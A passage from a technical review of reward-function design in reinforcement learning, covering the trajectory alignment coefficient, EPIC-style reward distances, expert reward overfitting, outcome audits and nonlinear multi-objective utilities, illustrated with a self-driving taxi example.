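Here $P$ is the number of concordant pairs and $Q$ is the number of discordant pairs. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the expert's. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree on every pair, and −1 means they are opposite.

Their worked example uses Knox's successful trip, parked car and crash, together with his car that crashes on one trip in ten. The reward ranks this last car above the parked one, although most people would rank it lower. The other five of the six pairs are concordant:

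$$\sigma=\frac{5-1}{\sqrt{6\times6}}\approx0.67$$

The coefficient detects the fault only because one of the four items is a gamble. Without the gamble, the other three items are in the right order and the coefficient is 1. The gamble can be included because the definition covers any probability distribution over trajectories, with a single trajectory as a special case, and ranks distributions by expected return.

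The coefficient weights all pairs equally. Twenty items make 190 pairs, so one discordant pair lowers the coefficient only from 1 to 0.99, whether it involves a slightly rough ride or a fatal crash. The designer should therefore look at the discordant pairs as well as the coefficient.

Some changes to a reward do not affect which policies are better, so they should not affect the coefficient either. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end and have discounted returns, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the coefficient. They prove the same for potential-based shaping in these tasks, provided that the two items in each pair have the same starting state or the same distribution of starting states.

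Shaping can reverse the order of two trips that start in different places. If the potential is minus the distance still to go, with a final potential of zero and no discounting, shaping adds 10 points to a trip that starts 10 km from its destination and 2 points to one that starts 2 km away. The EARS experiments, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) report in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this by ranking 500 trajectories with the same starting state. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also change the order, because it adds more to a long drive than to a short one.

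The choice of trajectories also affects the result. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied behaviour, which they get from partly trained agents. They scored 54 rewards with small sets of trajectories and again with a set of 1,200. The rank correlation with scores from the full set averaged 0.83 for 12 trajectories and 0.93 for 25. These figures come from one simple task, and every item was a single trajectory.

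### What a ranking of single trips misses

Suppose, as before, that passengers value no trip at 0, half a trip at 0.1 and a complete trip at 1, and that the reward equals the share of the route covered. The reward ranks these three trips correctly, so the coefficient is 1. Yet the car that always stops halfway still earns the same average reward as the car that completes half its trips.

More single trips don't help. Every utility that rises with progress puts them in the same order, however it curves, so the coefficient would be 1 with a thousand of them. The designer has to add a gamble:

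| Item | Passengers' expected utility | Expected reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete trip | 1 | 1 |
| Half the trips completed, the rest cancelled | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always stopping halfway | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No trip | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six pairs are now concordant and the reward ties the sixth, so the coefficient falls to $5/\sqrt{6\times5}\approx0.91$. If the designer estimates the expected returns from test runs, sampling noise will usually break the tie, and the coefficient will then be 1 or 0.67.

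The result is clearer if the gamble has different odds. Passengers rank the service that cancels trips above the halfway car if the service completes more than 10% of its trips, but it earns more reward than the halfway car only if it completes more than 50%. If it completes 30%, passengers rank it above the halfway car while the reward ranks it below. The coefficient is then 0.67, and this value is not due to chance.

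Interactions can go undetected in the same way. Half of car A's trips were safe arrivals, and the people who preferred it ranked the four possible results, from best to worst, as safe arrival, staying at home, arrival after a crash, and crash without arrival. A reward of 1 for arriving and −2 for crashing gives these results returns of 1, 0, −1 and −2. The returns match the people's ranking exactly, but car A still has the same average return as car B, which had no safe arrivals.

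When several attributes can each take many values, rankings of single trajectories may reveal a curve or an interaction, as the shop's answers about tabletops and legs did. They can also reveal timing and measurement ties if the people ranking watch the whole drive rather than read a list of attribute totals, which would hide both.

### Studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, the simulation of an agent that needs food and water. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Each participant chose between two reward functions in four rounds under each of three conditions: seeing only the reward functions, also seeing the coefficient, and seeing both along with a plot of the two rankings.

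| | Rewards only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chose the reward that trained better policies | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time, in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The differences in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also leave out the work of producing the expert's ranking.

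The choices were easier than they look, because in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while agents trained on the other averaged about 30 or more. The study therefore tested whether people could tell a reward that works from one that hardly works. It also used no human expert. The researchers ranked 12 single trajectories by the number of steps without hunger and judged the trained policies by the same number. Since the goal was linear in that number, the study could not have revealed a problem like the halfway tie.

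In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners to adjust the weights themselves for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task whose reward is a weighted sum of eight attributes. Beforehand, one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. All eleven practitioners saw the return of every clip they were shown, and six also saw the coefficient.

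The researchers trained agents on each final reward and counted how often they touched down on the landing pad, which they measured separately from the reward. The success rate averaged 63% (standard error 18 percentage points) for the practitioners who saw the coefficient and 20% (standard error 20 points) for the other five. With only five rewards, an average of 20% and a standard error of 20 points are possible only if one reward led to almost perfect landings and the other four to almost none. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but another participant or two could change it a lot. The coefficient didn't save much work, since its users changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

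Muslimani, Du and colleagues therefore turned the coefficient into Soft-TAC, a training objective for learning the reward. In three simulated tasks, the learned rewards did at least as well as those from the usual Bradley–Terry method. They prove that, in the limit where Soft-TAC counts only the order of each pair, all rewards that order every pair correctly are equally good under this objective. If the pairs contain only single trajectories, a reward with the halfway tie is therefore as good as one without it.

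### Distances between reward functions

Before the coefficient, researchers had developed ways to compare two reward functions directly. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They believe it was the first method to evaluate rewards quantitatively without training a policy.

They wanted an alternative to training a policy on a reward and watching what the policy does. A good reward fails that test if the algorithm trains badly. A bad reward can also pass it, for example if people prefer the motorway to the main road and the main road to a farm track, but the reward ranks the farm track above the main road. The car takes the motorway in every test, but takes the farm track when the motorway is closed.

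EPIC first removes the effect of any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. If the reward contains a potential-based term $\gamma P(s')-P(s)$, the averages contain the same amounts with the opposite sign, so the term cancels. The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is

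$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and opposite ones a distance of 1.

Designers normally want to ignore shaping, but doing so can hide the halfway tie. Take two rewards with the same collision penalty on a 10 km route. One gives 0.1 for every kilometre, while the other gives 0.02 for each of the first five and 0.18 for each of the last five. Only the second breaks the tie. But at each step the two rewards differ by the change in a function of the car's position, which is undiscounted potential-based shaping, so their EPIC distance with $\gamma=1$ is 0.

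However, the car keeps its points wherever it stops. In the endless, discounted tasks that Gleave and colleagues assume, discounting shrinks the last potential to zero. To detect the difference on a drive that ends, the designer would have to add a final state to the model and make sure the sample includes enough of the steps leading into it.

EPIC also needs a reference reward. Researchers have one in a benchmark where they wrote the true reward themselves, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances like EPIC particularly for evaluation on data that contain true rewards. A designer writing the first reward for a taxi has no such reference. The designer can measure how much two candidate rewards differ, but if both leave out the cyclists' fright, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

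Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits regret, the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The limit holds only if the sample includes the kinds of steps that the best policies take. To show what happens otherwise, they built a maze reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Policies trained on Mirage did badly, even though its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from a random policy and 0.00005 on steps from an expert. The distance rose to 0.397 on steps from a mixture of the two policies, which visited the spot.

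Later distances differ from EPIC in which steps they use and what their results guarantee. EPIC pairs states at random, so a learned reward may have to score steps unlike anything in its training data, such as a robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces a distance that uses a model of the environment to choose steps that are nearly possible. In two simulated settings, this distance predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

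In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) ask how far the return under one reward could fall when a change of policy does not lower the return under another. Their distances set both an upper and a lower limit on the worst such fall, and they show that EPIC sets neither. The lower limit matters because without it two rewards could be far apart even though mistaking one for the other does little harm, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out.

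Both newer methods depend on how the environment behaves, so a designer who moves a car from dry roads to icy ones has to recalculate the distance. Both also ignore potential-based shaping, so the difficulty with progress remains, and both still need a second reward as a reference.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward function that passes these tests may still train poorly, and one that trains well may do so with only one algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in an environment called Hungry-Thirsty. Each of their reward functions gave every combination of hunger and thirst a value from a fixed list of nine. After removing the functions that were obviously wrong, they had 5,196 left.

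They trained agents on every reward under different settings, ten times each, and added up the steps without hunger over all of training. The resulting rankings of the rewards hardly agreed. Kendall's tau-b was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates. For 107 rewards that experts had written, the correlations between the rankings from four common algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of these rewards led to about 46 steps without hunger per episode with one algorithm and almost none with another.

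Overfitting is only part of the explanation. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so the low correlation between discount factors may partly reflect a different task. The totals also cover all of training, so a reward scores worse if the agent learns the right behaviour from it slowly. The comparison between learning rates avoids the first problem but not the second. Even so, a designer who gets a good result with one algorithm and one group of settings has only weak evidence that the reward is good.

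Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) overfitted their rewards. They counted a reward as overfitted if one of the expert's earlier attempts beat it by 20,000 points with at least one of three standard algorithms. That margin equals only four steps without hunger per episode, so the definition includes some small mistakes.

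More seriously, 53% of the experts submitted rewards that were wrong for the task, meaning that the best policy for the reward performed worse than the best policy for the true goal in at least one layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, but only 47% were still correct when the two were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to experts judging each state by how desirable it is. The expert whose reward kept the agent beside the water judged states this way. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. Nearly all (97%) added reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true goal alone.

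In a user study, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people without AI training specified rewards and goals about equally well, though they strongly preferred goals. This doesn't contradict the results for experts, because the study used a different standard. Rani and colleagues call an objective correct if the desired behaviour is among the best under it, even when other behaviour ties with it, so a reward of zero everywhere would qualify. They call objectives that allow such ties underspecified.

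### Auditing trained policies by their outcomes

Booth and colleagues could find these errors because they measured success separately from the reward. A team training a driving policy can do the same by choosing outcome variables before training, then recording them for every test trip along with the return and the attribute totals.

The team needs several policies to compare, ideally from different algorithms and settings, all tested from the same starting points. The team should train these policies from scratch on the reward it wants to judge. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, two methods each learned a reward and a policy together. Those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 on the true reward, about as well as a policy trained on it directly, but new policies trained on the learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

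Suppose that two policies have the same average return over 1,000 trips and that their passengers arrive 5 minutes late on average. One is 5 minutes late every time. The other is on time on 900 trips and 50 minutes late on the remaining 100. A chart of the delays would show this difference, but a table of averages would not. The team also has to count how often each combination of outcomes occurs, because car A and car B would look identical on separate charts of arrivals and crashes.

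When two policies have nearly equal returns but different outcomes, the team can find the kind of tie by working down this list and stopping at the first difference:

| First difference between the policies | Kind of tie |
|---|---|
| The average attribute totals | Weights |
| How often one attribute total takes each value | Curvature |
| How often values of different attributes occur together | Interaction |
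| When events happen during a drive | Timing |
| Only outcomes that no attribute records | Measurement |

A difference is a fault only if the people affected care about it, so the team should ask them which policy they prefer. Measuring rare outcomes requires many trips. If 1,000 trips contain no crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

Training may produce only one of the tied policies, leaving nothing to compare. The team can look for others by retraining with a very small bonus added to the reward, then with a small penalty on something else instead. In the halfway example, a term of 0.01 decided which policy scored higher. If such small terms change the outcome a lot, the original reward doesn't determine it. The algorithm may miss a tied policy, so finding no others doesn't prove that there are no ties.

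| Measure | What it needs | Ties it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient with single trajectories | People's ranking of complete drives | Weights, timing and measurement; curvature and interaction only if they change the order of single drives |
| Coefficient with gambles | The same, plus preferences between gambles | All five kinds, if the list includes a suitable case and people see what matters in it |
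| EPIC and later distances | A reference reward and a broad sample of steps; the newer distances also need information about how the environment behaves | Only ties that the reference reward breaks, and not reliably when the difference has the form of shaping |
| Average return of trained policies | Trained policies and test runs | None |
| Outcome audit | Several trained policies, separately measured outcomes and people's preferences | All five kinds, but only between policies that training produced |

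## Replacing the weighted sum with a nonlinear utility

Suppose an audit finds two policies with nearly the same return but very different outcomes. Changing the weights or adding an attribute often breaks such a tie while keeping the reward a weighted sum. If the tie comes from curvature or interaction and the designer has no suitable attribute, the designer can make a more drastic change. The table lists six, starting with the mildest. In the table, $x_i$ is the total of attribute $i$ over one run, counted so that more is better, $J_i$ is the average of $x_i$ over runs, and $G$ is the return.

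| Change | Score or rule | Ties it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | $E\big[f(x_1)+\sum_{i>1}w_ix_i\big]$ | Curvature |
| Interaction term | $E\big[\sum_i w_ix_i+c\,x_1x_2\big]$ | Interaction |
| Threshold or conjunction | $P(x_1\ge c_1\text{ and }x_2\ge c_2)$ | Curvature and interaction |
| Constraint | Maximise $J_2$ while keeping $J_1\ge c$ | Weights |
| Priority order | Maximise $J_1$, then maximise $J_2$ among the policies that tie on $J_1$ | Weights |
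| Objective on the distribution | Average of $G$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs | Curvature and interaction, if they change the spread of returns |

All six use the same totals as the weighted sum, so none of them can break a timing or measurement tie.

### How each change can go wrong

A utility curve is reliable only over the range of totals the designer has checked. Skalse and Abate list $x-\alpha x^2$ among the standard utilities for risk aversion, but it falls once $x$ passes $1/(2\alpha)$. If $x$ is kilometres of progress and $\alpha=0.02$, utility peaks at 25 km. A car on a 40 km route then scores 12.5 for stopping at 25 km and 8 for completing the route.

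The designer also has to apply the nonlinear utility to the right quantity. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes a utility of the whole run from a utility applied to each step and then added up. If the penalty for $x$ hard brakes on a trip is $x^2$, six hard brakes give a penalty of 36. Squaring the count at each step instead gives $1^2=1$ per hard brake, for a total of 6, so the penalty becomes linear. Scoring each step separately is appropriate when a combination is bad at the moment it occurs, such as high speed with a short gap to the car ahead.

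Interaction terms can reward behaviour that is poor in every respect. If arrival time and comfort are both measured relative to a typical trip, a trip that is 2 points worse on one and 3 points worse on the other has a product of +6, the same as a trip that is better by those amounts. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, met a related problem with a simulated two-legged walker. They scored each run by

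$$\frac{(\text{distance})^{\rho}}{(\text{energy})^{1-\rho}}$$

With $\rho=0.1$, a walker that halves both its distance and its energy use raises its score by 74%. The trained walker frequently collapsed. Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding a term for how far the average safety reward exceeded 80% of its maximum.

A utility that only rewards passing a threshold gives a near miss the same value as a disaster. Suppose a passenger has a train to catch, and the designer maximises the chance of arriving within 35 minutes without a crash. A car that is running late and would arrive safely after 36 minutes scores 0. If it overtakes recklessly, with a 5% chance of arriving on time and a 95% chance of crashing, it scores 0.05. The objective in *R2L* (2025), the probability that the return exceeds a set level, carries the same danger. The method adds the amount of return still needed to the state,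 so the agent can detect when only a gamble will reach that level.

A constraint gives no credit for doing better than the limit. If the limit is one crash per 100,000 km, a policy that just meets it ranks above one that crashes a tenth as often but takes a second longer. Like any rule about averages, a limit on average progress can't distinguish a car that takes every passenger halfway from one that cancels half its trips. A limit on the share of passengers left partway would distinguish them, but it requires adding that share as a new attribute.

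If every metre of driving adds some risk, a car that strictly ranks safety above speed will never drive. The usual remedy is to require a minimum level of safety and then maximise speed, which turns the priority order back into a constraint. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue instead for a smooth trade-off in which gains have diminishing returns and penalties grow exponentially with losses. In a toy problem about breakable bottles, their agent found a solution faster than one that first had to reach a safety threshold. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and very cautious settings might never act, and suggest that this may be a good time for it to ask a person.

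An objective on the distribution can break a tie in the wrong direction. The best-known such objective is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. Over the worst half of its trips, the car that cancels half of them makes no progress, while the car that always stops halfway averages 0.5. The objective therefore ranks the halfway car higher, although passengers prefer the other. Using the passengers' utilities instead of progress doesn't change the ranking, because the halfway car then scores 0.1 and the other still scores 0. The objective is wrong for these passengers because it counts only the worst trips, and they are willing to risk a cancelled trip for the chance of a complete one.

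### The price of a fixed weight

Designers often turn to constraints because they want a rule to hold however valuable the task is. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, a draft dated November 2026, show why fixed weights can't do this in a simple model. An agent chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Each situation has task stakes $u_T$ and conduct stakes $u_C$, which measure how strongly each objective favours its own action. A fixed linear policy chooses the task with probability

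$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_Tu_T-\theta_Cu_C)}}$$

and uses the same two weights in every situation. If $\theta_T$ is positive, this probability approaches 1 as the task stakes rise, even in situations where people never approve of breaking the rule. If $\theta_T$ is zero, the agent ignores the task stakes, but then it completes the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

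Brennan and colleagues measure the cost in a population of copies of an agent, where only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. Their example has 144 equally likely situations, with both stakes ranging from 0.25 to 3. In the 60 situations where the conduct stakes are 2 or more, people never reward the task action. The best fixed weights are $\theta_T=2.18$ and $\theta_C=2.98$. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, an agent with these weights breaks the rule more often than not once the task stakes exceed

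$$\frac{2.98\times2.5}{2.18}\approx3.4$$

which Brennan and colleagues call the rule's price. Compared with the best possible policy, the population loses 0.074 in logarithmic growth per generation, or about 7%. They also test a policy that counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation and follows those proportions. It loses only 0.005 after 20,000 generations, and does better than the fixed weights after about 1,260, or nine experiences of each situation.

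The result applies to a weighted sum of these two stakes, and adding a better attribute would change it. Suppose the designer adds an attribute that is 1 whenever the conduct stakes are 2 or more, and gives it a weight of −10. With task stakes of at most 3, the chance of a violation is then below one in 10,000. High enough task stakes would still outweigh the penalty, but no situation in the example has stakes that high. Brennan and colleagues note that the counting policy can be computed from a single score for each action, so its advantage does not come from keeping the objectives separate.

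Their measure of success, population growth, is also unusual. A population grows fastest if its copies split between the two actions in the proportions that people reward them, whereas a single agent maximising its own expected reward would always take the action that people reward more often. The growth figures are therefore of little use for judging a single car, but a designer who puts a finite weight on a traffic rule faces the same dilemma.

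### Scoring each run or scoring the average

A curve, an interaction term or a threshold is applied to each run before averaging, while the constraint and the priority order in the table are applied to the averages. The sequence matters even if the utility is the same. Suppose a taxi company serves two districts and can choose between three policies for a shift, which yield $(10,0)$, $(0,10)$ and $(4,4)$ completed trips in the two districts. The company's utility is the smaller number, $u=\min(x_1,x_2)$.

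No weighted sum selects $(4,4)$. With nonnegative weights $w$ and $1-w$, the policies score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4, and one of the first two scores is always at least 5. On a chart of the two totals, $(4,4)$ lies below the straight line from $(10,0)$ to $(0,10)$. *gTLO* (2022) describes the general problem that linear weights miss policies in non-convex regions, where the boundary of the achievable totals bends inwards.

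The company could also flip a coin before each shift and serve only one district:

| Policy | Average of the smaller total | Smaller of the average totals |
|---|---:|---:|
| $(10,0)$ every shift | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,10)$ every shift | 0 | 0 |
| Even mix of the two | 0 | 5 |
| $(4,4)$ every shift | 4 | 4 |

The middle column is the expected utility of each run, $E[u(x)]$, called the expected scalarised return. By this criterion, $(4,4)$ is best. The right-hand column is the utility of the expected totals, $u(E[x])$, called the scalarised expected return. The mix is best on this measure because it averages 5 trips in each district.

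According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), the first criterion suits users who get their utility from a single run, and the second suits users who get it from many. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades the chance of a cure against side effects, where each patient cares only about their own result. Similarly, a passenger who has a fast but sickening ride gains nothing from another passenger's slow and smooth one, so the designer should score each trip separately. A company that has promised both districts a certain level of service over a year can score the average.

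The second criterion works for the company only if good shifts make up for bad ones. A resident who needs a taxi tonight doesn't benefit from ten trips tomorrow. The designer therefore has to decide how long a period to count as one run. If residents can wait a day, a run could be two shifts. Alternating between the districts then yields $(10,10)$, which beats the $(8,8)$ from two balanced shifts even when the company scores each run. Flipping a coin for each shift is less reliable, because the same district may come up several times in a row. If the utility is the smaller of the two districts' totals, the coin flip beats the balanced policy only when a run lasts at least 16 shifts.

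### Running totals and their use after training

To maximise the expected utility of each run, an agent usually has to base its actions on the rewards it has already accumulated. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a two-step example in which the utility is again the smaller of two totals. The first step adds 4 to one of the totals at random. In the second step, the agent chooses which total receives another 4. An agent that uses the running totals always ends with $(4,4)$ and scores 4. An agent that uses only the current state adds to the same total half the time, ends with $(8,0)$ or $(0,8)$ on those runs, and averages 2 over all runs.

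Once the state includes the attributes' running totals, rewarding the agent with the change in utility at each step makes the task an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But the agent must then keep measuring the attributes after training. For example, a car whose reward is a nonlinear function of total discomfort has to track how uncomfortable its current passenger has been so far, whereas a car with a linear reward needs no discomfort reports once trained.

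Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing measurements, but the predictions may leave out what the agent needs. In their example, the model learns that the first step adds $(2,2)$ on average. This prediction doesn't show which total is behind, so the score of an agent that uses it falls to 2 again. They then add another first action that leads to $(3,3)$ for certain. This action is the worse choice when the agent has true measurements, since 3 is less than 4, but the better choice when it has only predictions. A developer who knows that the measurements will be unavailable should therefore use the predictions during training too.

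If the utility depends only on whether something has happened, a much smaller memory is enough. A reward machine consists of a few memory states, a reward formula for each, and rules for moving between them. For the people who preferred car A, which arrived safely on half its trips, two memory states are enough, "no crash yet" and "crashed". The reward for a crash is −0.5, and the reward for arriving is 0.5 before a crash but only 0.1 after one. These rewards reproduce all four utilities those people gave, measured relative to staying at home. The machine only doubles the number of states, while a running total could multiply it by thousands.

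### An algorithm for the expected utility of each run

The most direct algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, extend the usual equations for this to include the time and the running totals. Let $V_t(s,x)$ be the highest expected utility the agent can achieve from step $t$ onwards if it is in state $s$ with running totals $x$. For a run of $T$ steps,

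$$V_T(s,x)=u(x),\qquad V_t(s,x)=\max_a E\big[V_{t+1}(s',x+r)\big]$$

where $r$ lists what the step adds to each total. A computer can solve these equations with a table:

1. Round the possible running totals to a grid, and make an entry for every combination of time, state and rounded totals.
2. For each combination at time $T$, enter the utility of its totals.
3. Go back one step. For each combination, work out the average of the entries that each action could lead to, then record the best action and its average.
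4. Repeat until the first step.
5. To use the policy, keep count of the totals during the run and look up the recorded action.

In Vamplew and Foale's example, the table has a 4 for both situations that can follow the first step, because in each some choice leads to $(4,4)$. The entry for the start is then also 4.

If the utility is the smaller total and each step rounds the totals down to a multiple of $\delta$, then after $T$ steps each total is at most $T\delta$ too low, and so is the utility. The policy in the table therefore loses at most $T\delta$ in utility compared with the best one.

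This guarantee requires a very large table. For a task with 100 states, 50 steps and two totals between 0 and 50, limiting the loss to 1 requires $\delta=0.02$, which gives about 2,500 values for each total and 31 billion entries in the table. A third total multiplies the number of entries by another 2,500. If the totals are always whole numbers, no rounding is necessary and two totals need only 13 million entries.

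Peng and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an approximately optimal policy in pseudopolynomial time if the utility is smooth and the number of attributes is fixed. Pseudopolynomial means that the running time depends on how large the numbers involved are, such as the largest possible total, and not just on how many digits they have. Designers may have to accept an approximation, because *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes exact optimisation as intractable for Nash welfare, a utility based on the product of the totals.

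### Training on averages, limits and distributions

For a smooth utility of the average totals, an algorithm can improve the policy by following the gradient, as Skalse and Abate suggest. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla u(J_1,\dots,J_k)=\sum_i\frac{\partial u}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla J_i$$

so each update is the one that a weighted sum would produce, with weights that change as the averages change. Suppose the taxi company's utility is $\log J_1+\log J_2$ and its policy averages 8 trips in one district and 2 in the other. The current weights are $1/8$ and $1/2$, so a trip in the neglected district counts four times as much. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization*, built an algorithm on this rule that learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective.

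A common method for constraints also adjusts a weight during training. To maximise $J_2$ while keeping $J_1$ at 5 or more, the program trains on the reward for $x_2+\lambda x_1$, raising $\lambda$ when $J_1$ is below 5 and lowering it when $J_1$ is above. With the taxi company's three policies, $\lambda$ keeps moving back and forth around 1, because the best policy is $(0,10)$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and $(10,0)$ when it is above. The last policy in training therefore serves only one district. To meet the constraint without making more trips in the first district than required, the company must keep both policies and choose between them at random, which yields an average of 5 trips in each district.

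In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first algorithm for priority orders with a proven limit on regret, the reward lost while learning. The limit for each objective grows with the square root of the number of runs, so the average loss per run shrinks. The proof applies to tasks whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, which is a strong assumption for traffic.

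Objectives on the whole distribution call for a different kind of estimate. An ordinary algorithm estimates the average return that will follow each action, while a distributional algorithm estimates the probability of every possible return. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine this with a running total that they call the stock:

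$$c_{t+1}=\frac{c_t+r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, this is a starting value plus the sum of past rewards. With discounting, dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. The method covers conditional value-at-risk, limits on returns, and goals such as keeping several returns near a target. The designer can change the goal after training by changing the starting value. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various scores on request.

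Conditional value-at-risk shows how the starting value helps. It equals

$$\max_b\left\{b-\frac1\alpha E\big[\max(b-G,0)\big]\right\}$$

For any fixed $b$, this is the expected value of a function of the return with a single bend at $b$. An algorithm that can optimize a nonlinear utility can therefore also optimize for the worst tenth of runs, provided it finds the right $b$.

### Results in simulated tasks

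Kim and colleagues' algorithm handles both criteria by maximising $G(E[F(x)])$, where $F$ is a curve applied to each run and $G$ is now a curve applied to the averages. It learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. It adds the running totals to the states in those runs, then estimates how much more or less often the best policy would take each step than the data does, and trains a policy to imitate the steps in those proportions. A penalty discourages policies that depart far from the data.

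Their clearest test is a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. Over 100 runs, the policy trained on the expected utility of each run consistently served both groups. The policy trained on the utility of the averages served only one group in each run, and which group it served varied between runs. In one recorded situation, the taxi had already served the first group three times by step 25. The policy trained on expected utility then switched to the second group, while the other policy kept serving the first. This is the pattern expected from the example with $(4,4)$. In a maze task with three objectives, training on the utility of the averages gave higher average totals but much more variation between runs.

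Another experiment gives less reason to abandon linear rewards. A simulated four-legged robot could move in two directions, and its utility rose exponentially with the distance in each, so specialising in one direction gave higher utility. The best nonlinear method scored 1,251 on average, and a second version scored 1,067. A linear reward with equal weights scored 685, but one with all the weight on the second direction scored 1,221. A designer who had tried three sets of weights would therefore have come within 3% of the best result without any running totals. When Kim and colleagues applied a nonlinear function to the averages, the robot specialised in one direction on 67% of runs and in the other on 33%. They point out that this balance would be hard to achieve by tuning weights.

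### Tests in place of a reward formula

Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, let the designer write tests of whole trajectories instead of a reward. A pass-fail test gives 1 or 0, for example for whether a walking robot's torso stays above 1.2 metres. An indicative test gives a number, such as the height itself. If $z_i(\tau)$ is the result of the $i$-th of $m$ pass-fail tests, the goal is a policy with

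$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i(\tau)\Big]=m$$

which means that every run passes every test. This is a conjunction of thresholds, so it can break curvature and interaction ties. A test can also depend on timing, because it receives the whole trajectory.

A policy that passes no tests yet needs some guidance, so the algorithm compares pairs of recorded trajectories:

1. If both pass every test, they are equally good.
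2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass the same number, the algorithm goes through the tests from the hardest to the easiest, judged by past pass rates. The first test that only one of them passes decides.
4. If they pass the same tests, the indicative tests decide, starting with the one on which past results have been least satisfactory.

A neural network then learns to score trajectories in agreement with these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. A second network divides each score into rewards for individual steps, and a standard algorithm trains the policy on these rewards.

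Yu and colleagues prove that training brings the policy closer to passing all the tests if trajectories nearer to that goal never score lower than those farther from it. But the algorithm can't measure how near a trajectory is, and the four comparison rules are only a plausible substitute, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method works.

In simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs per method, policies trained on tests did about as well as or better than policies trained on the benchmark's own rewards. In a running task, the robot trained on the benchmark's reward stayed upright but not tall enough, although the reward weighted height three times as heavily as uprightness. The policy trained on tests met both requirements at a similar speed, but its performance was less stable. The tests used only quantities from the benchmark's reward, so the experiments don't show whether designers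 could choose good tests from scratch. The benchmark's reward also wasn't a weighted sum, because it multiplied speed by a combination of height and uprightness.

The second comparison rule could be dangerous for a car. Suppose the tests are "no collision", "on time" and "smooth". The algorithm ranks a smooth, on-time trip that ends in a collision above a safe trip that is late and rough, because the first passes two tests and the second passes one. This does no harm if the car eventually passes all three tests on every trip, but in heavy traffic that may be impossible. Dividing the scores into rewards for single steps can also be inaccurate, because those rewards depend only on the current state and action. If a test concerns the whole run, such as a limit on hard braking, the state needs to include a running count for the division to be accurate.

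### What nonlinear designs cost

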